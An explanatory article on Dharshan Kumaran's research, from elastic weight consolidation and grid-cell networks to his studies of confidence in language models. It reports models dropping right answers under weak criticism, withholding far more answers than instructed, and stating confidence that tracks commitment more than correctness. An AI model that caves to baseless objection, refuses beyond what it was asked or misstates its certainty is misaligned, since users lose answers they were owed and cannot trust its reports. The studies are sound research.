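In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) found a problem that begins with the third task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had described adding a penalty for each earlier task that pulls the weights towards their values at the end of that task. Suppose that a single weight works best at 0 for task A and at 2 for task B, and that both tasks matter equally. The network learns A and sets the weight to 0, then learns B under the penalty and settles at 1, a fair compromise. During task C, one penalty pulls the weight towards 0 and another pulls it towards 1, so together they pull it towards 0.5. Task A is counted twice, because it had already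 helped to determine the 1. Huszár proposed a single penalty that pulls towards the latest value, with the strengths for all earlier tasks added together. This version needs no extra storage as tasks accumulate.

In their 2018 reply in *PNAS*, Kirkpatrick and colleagues agreed that the two penalties differ when there are more than two tasks, but defended their own as empirically valid. That defence doesn't remove the flaw in the derivation. Huszár had already pointed out that researchers who tune λ can offset the bias towards early tasks and might never see it in experiments. The original penalty may work well enough in practice, but Huszár's follows more consistently from the theory that both sides accepted.

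Researchers still use and study EWC. In a replication with the same title as the original paper, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on two sets of altered digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) identified another flaw: examples that the network already handles well contribute almost nothing to the measured importance of the weights, so later training can still make the network forget them.

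According to the contributions statement, Kumaran helped to design the algorithm and write the paper. Others ran the experiments.

### What neuroscience could offer AI

Kumaran and Hassabis made the general case for borrowing from neuroscience in AI in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review in *Neuron* with Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. Christopher Summerfield is an Oxford neuroscientist, not the Jennifer Summerfield who worked with Kumaran at UCL. Botvinick's path resembled Kumaran's. He completed medical studies and then a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience, and joined DeepMind in 2016, according to the Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*.

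In the review, the four authors argued that neuroscience has two uses. It can inspire new algorithms, as synaptic consolidation inspired EWC. It can also validate existing algorithms by showing that the brain uses something similar. For example, in temporal-difference learning, a program learns from the gap between the reward it predicted and what it then observes. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells in the midbrain change their firing in much the same way when a reward is better or worse than expected. The authors argued that a match like this should encourage engineers to persist with a method that doesn't yet perform well. They were more interested in the brain's general methods than in having engineers copy its wiring.

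The argument for inspiration is hard to dispute, since a good idea can come from anywhere. The argument for validation is weaker, because brains evolved under limits on energy and space that computers don't share, so a method that suits a brain may be a poor choice for a machine.

Botvinick and Kumaran soon also used AI to explain the brain. In 2018, they proposed with Jane Wang and others that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex until its activity becomes a second, faster learning system. This second system could adapt to a new problem without further changes to the connections in the prefrontal cortex.

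AlphaZero, described in *Science* the same year, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, and beat leading programs in all three. Kumaran was ninth of the paper's 13 authors. As a grandmaster, he presumably helped to assess its chess. The project was on reinforcement learning and search, and had little connection to his research on memory.

By 2026 the case for borrowing from the brain looked weaker. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who had spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, described how neuroscience and AI had diverged and where they might still meet. According to the article, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still be useful to AI in the long term.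 In the same magazine's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, wrote more bluntly that recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery". From an analysis of citations, he concluded that the connection is real and growing but narrow, and that much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. The examples in the 2017 review largely fit that description, since the ideas behind replay and temporal-difference learning were already decades old.

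### Grid cells in a trained network

Kumaran's most disputed work at DeepMind also concerned the link between brains and machines. It involved grid cells, nerve cells in the entorhinal cortex that May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues reported in 2005. Unlike a place cell, a grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many points that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Theorists suspected that grid cells help an animal track its position from its own movements (path integration) and work out the direct route to a goal.

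In "Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents" (*Nature*, 2018), Andrea Banino, Caswell Barry, Kumaran and others trained a network on path integration. It received the speed and turns of a simulated rat in a square enclosure, and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal the direction of the head. Although nobody had programmed grid cells into the network, 129 of the 512 units in one layer (25.2%) developed grid-like patterns. The patterns came in three sizes, each about 1.5 times as large as the one before, a ratio similar to that in rodents. They depended on a common training technique that randomly switches off some units.

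The researchers then built the network into an agent that had to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent outperformed an expert human player and agents without grid-like units, and it took shortcuts when doors opened. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing other units. Kumaran was the last of the 26 authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the project.

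Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the first half of this in "No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience" (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration under many settings. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like patterns. The result depended heavily on the design of the simulated place cells. Grids appeared most reliably when each place cell had a ring of inhibition of a carefully chosen width around its centre. They argued that researchers had put the grids in through such choices, and that networks of this kind therefore offered little evidence about why brains have grid cells.

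Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published a mathematical theory of how grids form in trained networks, answered the same year. They didn't dispute that many networks fail to develop grids. Their theory predicts which place cell designs produce grids, and they reported that grids appeared reliably with those designs and not with the others. Schaeffer and his co-authors replied in 2023 that the theory was only a rough guide to what trained networks do.

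Both sides agree that path integration alone isn't enough to produce a grid-like code. They disagree about whether the extra conditions are a discovery or an assumption, which depends largely on whether real place cells meet them. If they don't, the 2018 network is poor evidence about the origin of grid cells in animals. This objection matters less for the navigation results, because a grid-like code could help an agent navigate however the code arose.

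## What does he do now, and what has he found about confidence in language models?

Kumaran still works at Google DeepMind, where he studies how language models judge their own answers. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, July 2026) lists him there without a job title. Viorica Patraucean, Petar Veličković and Simon Osindero, also at Google DeepMind, have co-written most of his recent papers. His other co-authors include Nathaniel Daw of Princeton University, and Stephen Fleming and Benedetto De Martino of UCL. Kumaran interprets many of his results using Fleming and Daw's 2017 theory of how people evaluate their own decisions.

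A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Kumaran's earlier work on these models was about reasoning. In 2022 he, McClelland, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and others reported that language models make some of the same logical mistakes as people. Take the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, which is obvious if you replace "roses" with "dogs". People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion. Like people, the models reasoned better when logic and common knowledge agreed. Tiwalayo Eisape and others later found that larger models were more logical than both smaller models and people, but still made some human-like errors.

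### Two measures of confidence

A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, *x*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*x*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ/*τ*)

When the model has to answer "a" or "b", its log-probability confidence is the probability of the letter it chooses. The temperature, *τ*, controls how extreme the probabilities are. For example, scores of 4 and 1 give the first option a probability of 95% when *τ* is 1, but 71% when *τ* is 3.3. Researchers use a separate set of questions to choose *τ* so that confidence matches accuracy, meaning that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. This match is called calibration.

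Verbal confidence is simpler. Someone asks the model how sure it is, and it replies with a number or a phrase such as "highly likely". Many companies don't let users see a model's probabilities, so this is often the only measure available.

To measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Kumaran mostly uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts a later decision.

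### Changing an answer

Language models can stubbornly defend a wrong answer, but they can also abandon a right one as soon as someone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of both in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

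In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers recorded the model's confidence, then asked again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, that agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. The researchers invented this other model, so they could choose its answer. Gemma had access to its own first answer only if the prompt contained it, so they could compare its second answers with and without that information, which would be impossible with people because they remember what they chose.

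The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition happened only because the model was answering afresh with some randomness. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though its earlier guess was no new evidence about the city.

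Two variations helped to explain the effect:

| Experiment | Changed when hidden | Changed when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The researchers used invented cities to test whether the model gave more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training. The bias remained when all the facts were in the prompt too, but it vanished when the visible answer was attributed to another model. The model was not merely copying the visible answer either, since it changed wrong answers planted by the researchers 74.5% of the time on an easy question about even numbers.

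To judge the response to advice, the researchers used Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the new confidence should be

(1 − *a*)*p* / [(1 − *a*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.7, confidence should fall to about 0.56. In the hidden condition, the model's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes, which would take it to about 0.27 in this example. Supportive advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far as it should. Even when a disagreeing adviser had 50% accuracy, which is chance level with two options, the model usually switched its answer unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

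Kumaran and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. But deference alone should also lead a model to give too much weight to agreement, and the model they tested hardly did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, showed the same two biases. The setting was artificial, and an argument from a real user might affect a model differently from a statistic about another model.

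### Declining to answer

A model's confidence could be something that researchers can measure but the model itself doesn't use. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by giving models the chance to abstain. Kumaran conceived the study, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, a much larger part than he had in the Atari project. The study, also in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had four phases:

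1. The model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded both kinds of confidence.
2. It answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a certain level, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its choices roughly followed a curve:

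P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((*C* − *T*)/*s*))

Here *C* is the confidence from the first phase, *T* is the level at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and *s* is how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, *T* was about 77% and *s* about 20 percentage points, so the model had a 73% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 57%, and still a 27% chance at 97%. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, its subject and wording, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia.

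The prompt encouraged caution, which may help explain why the threshold was as high as 77%. It advised the model to abstain if in doubt and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

The third phase used activation steering, which requires access to a model's internal activity, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. While the model worked on 500 other questions, they added this difference to its activity to steer it towards high confidence, or subtracted it to steer it towards low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

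This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it's less clear that the researchers changed only confidence. They had sorted the questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. Their steering direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, in which case we would expect it to change how often the model abstained. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between the abstain option and the real answers, but that figure has the same problem.

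In the fourth phase, the models abstained more as the required confidence rose, though they followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered whenever the required level was below 80%, but it abstained half the time when the required level was about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and picked the most effective one.

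Verbal confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, it helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence.

### What stated confidence measures

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found evidence that a model judges its confidence before it is asked for a rating and reports that judgment later, rather than working it out when asked. In Gemma 3 27B, information about confidence collected at the line break right after the answer, before the model reached the request for a rating. When the researchers replaced the activity there with activity from a low-confidence question, the model reported less confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking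 the model's access to the question and answer when it gave the rating made little difference.

The probabilities of the words in the answer explained only about 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that verbal confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated" self-evaluation. In Fleming and Daw's terms, it is second-order, because the model evaluates its answer separately after choosing it. A first-order system uses the same signal to choose an answer and to evaluate it. The signal is always strongest for the chosen answer, so the system can't easily notice its mistakes.

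In the follow-up *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the researchers showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were right. It accepted 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. Gemma's activity at the line break predicted well which mistakes it would catch. The same activity weakly predicted which mistakes it could correct (AUROC 0.61), while its stated confidence and probabilities did no better than chance. This small advantage suggests that the evaluation contains some knowledge about the answer.

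In June, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, his only recent paper on the subject without co-authors, returned to the odd result about abstention. He adapted an experiment in which a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. The model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what came next. Later it decided whether to commit to the answer or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran defined the decision–truth gap as

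AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of what the model will do than of whether the model is right. In four models that answer without reasoning step by step, the median gap was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for ratings in numbers, but only 0.02 for log-probability confidence. Four reasoning models had a median gap of 0.16 for ratings in words.

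The gap alone doesn't prove that verbal confidence measures something other than correctness, because there would be a gap even if every rating were an honest estimate of correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, but it can't predict correctness perfectly because some confident answers are wrong.

To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could predict. If answers with a certain probability usually get a rating of 70 and one of them gets 85, the remainder, or residual, is +15. He reasoned that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residuals should predict neither outcome. He also did the reverse, removing verbal confidence (the ratings in words) from log-probability confidence. These were the median AUROCs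 in the non-reasoning models:

| Residual | Abstention | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Log-probability confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

So the part of verbal confidence that was independent of log-probability confidence predicted what the model would do, but not whether it was right. This counts against the idea that the "noise" arises only when the model states its rating, but it doesn't exclude an error that affects both the rating and the later decision. If a quiz contestant trusted any answer that sounded familiar, their confidence would predict which answers they'd stand by better than it predicted which were right, even though they were sincerely trying to judge correctness. Kumaran allows for something like this, since he doesn't deny that verbal confidence is a form of confidence.

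The June result is compatible with the earlier claim of sophisticated self-evaluation, but "sophisticated" now seems too strong. The evaluation uses more than the answer's probability, yet in the non-reasoning models the additional information didn't make it more accurate. In Gemma 4, a newer model, activity just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The practical lesson for reasoning models is less clear. Verbal confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven comparisons, probably because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning.

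### What the answer's probability measures

If log-probability confidence is the better guide in simpler models, it may reflect the evidence for an answer, or it may be a rough preference that happens to match the truth. The July 2026 paper tested these explanations with tasks in which the strength of the evidence was known, such as judging which of two patches has the higher contrast.

The test comes from research on animals. Suppose the internal evidence is *d* = Δ + *ε*, where Δ is the real difference between the patches and *ε* is random noise. The sign of *d* determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines the confidence. When Δ is large, most answers are right and confident. An error occurs only when the noise outweighs Δ, usually by a small amount, so the rare mistakes should come with low confidence. As the task gets easier, confidence should therefore rise for right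 answers and fall for wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in the model Qwen 2.5 7B on three visual tasks and when it judged which of two cities had more people, although it got only 61.8% of the city questions right. Three other models showed the pattern on the visual tasks, with one exception. The pattern disappeared in harder questions about blurred scenes with several objects. The researchers didn't count this as a failure, because nobody knows exactly how blur changes the evidence a model uses. That's reasonable, but it limits their conclusion to simple decisions.

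They also told a model to withhold any answer that had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of the answers it gave were right. They described this as near-optimal, which is true for the answers it gave. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, so the model withheld far more than the instruction required.

### Acting against confidence

Other researchers have found a looser link between confidence and behaviour. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models forecast real events and then bet on them at market odds, answered trivia questions with a search tool they could use if unsure, and responded when a user told them that an answer was wrong.

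The models often bet against their own forecasts. No model's bets agreed with its forecasts more than 79% of the time in any setting. A model could reasonably move its forecast towards the market's after seeing the odds, but that wouldn't make the opposite bet attractive. Most of the models also bet correctly on a simple coin toss, so misunderstanding betting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the other two situations, the models were generally more cautious when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate. Better calibration did little to make a model more consistent.

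These findings don't contradict the abstention study, since confidence can influence a decision without fully determining it. GPT-4o, the main model in that study, was also among the most consistent when users challenged it. But Kumaran and colleagues showed their effect in multiple-choice questions where abstaining was one of the options. Pal and colleagues' findings are good reason not to assume that a model will use its confidence equally well when placing a bet or deciding whether to search.

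Kumaran's studies relied heavily on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and versions of Qwen. The newest models he tested included Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3. Models released since then could form or use confidence differently if their training differs.

### Views on safe deployment

Kumaran's comments on safety in these papers are about reliability. The change-of-mind study describes a reliable sense of confidence as critical to deploying language models safely. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues argued that when a model is unsure about a high-stakes question, for example in medicine, answering usually does more harm than refusing. The ICML paper warns that making models more trustworthy may encourage people to use them where the remaining failures have more serious consequences.

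In the June paper, Kumaran argues that users and other software generally shouldn't treat a model's stated confidence as the probability that its answer is correct. He suggests that developers train the internal state behind the stated confidence, not just its wording, to follow correctness more closely. He hasn't tested this, and his experiments don't show which part of training causes the mismatch between confidence and correctness.
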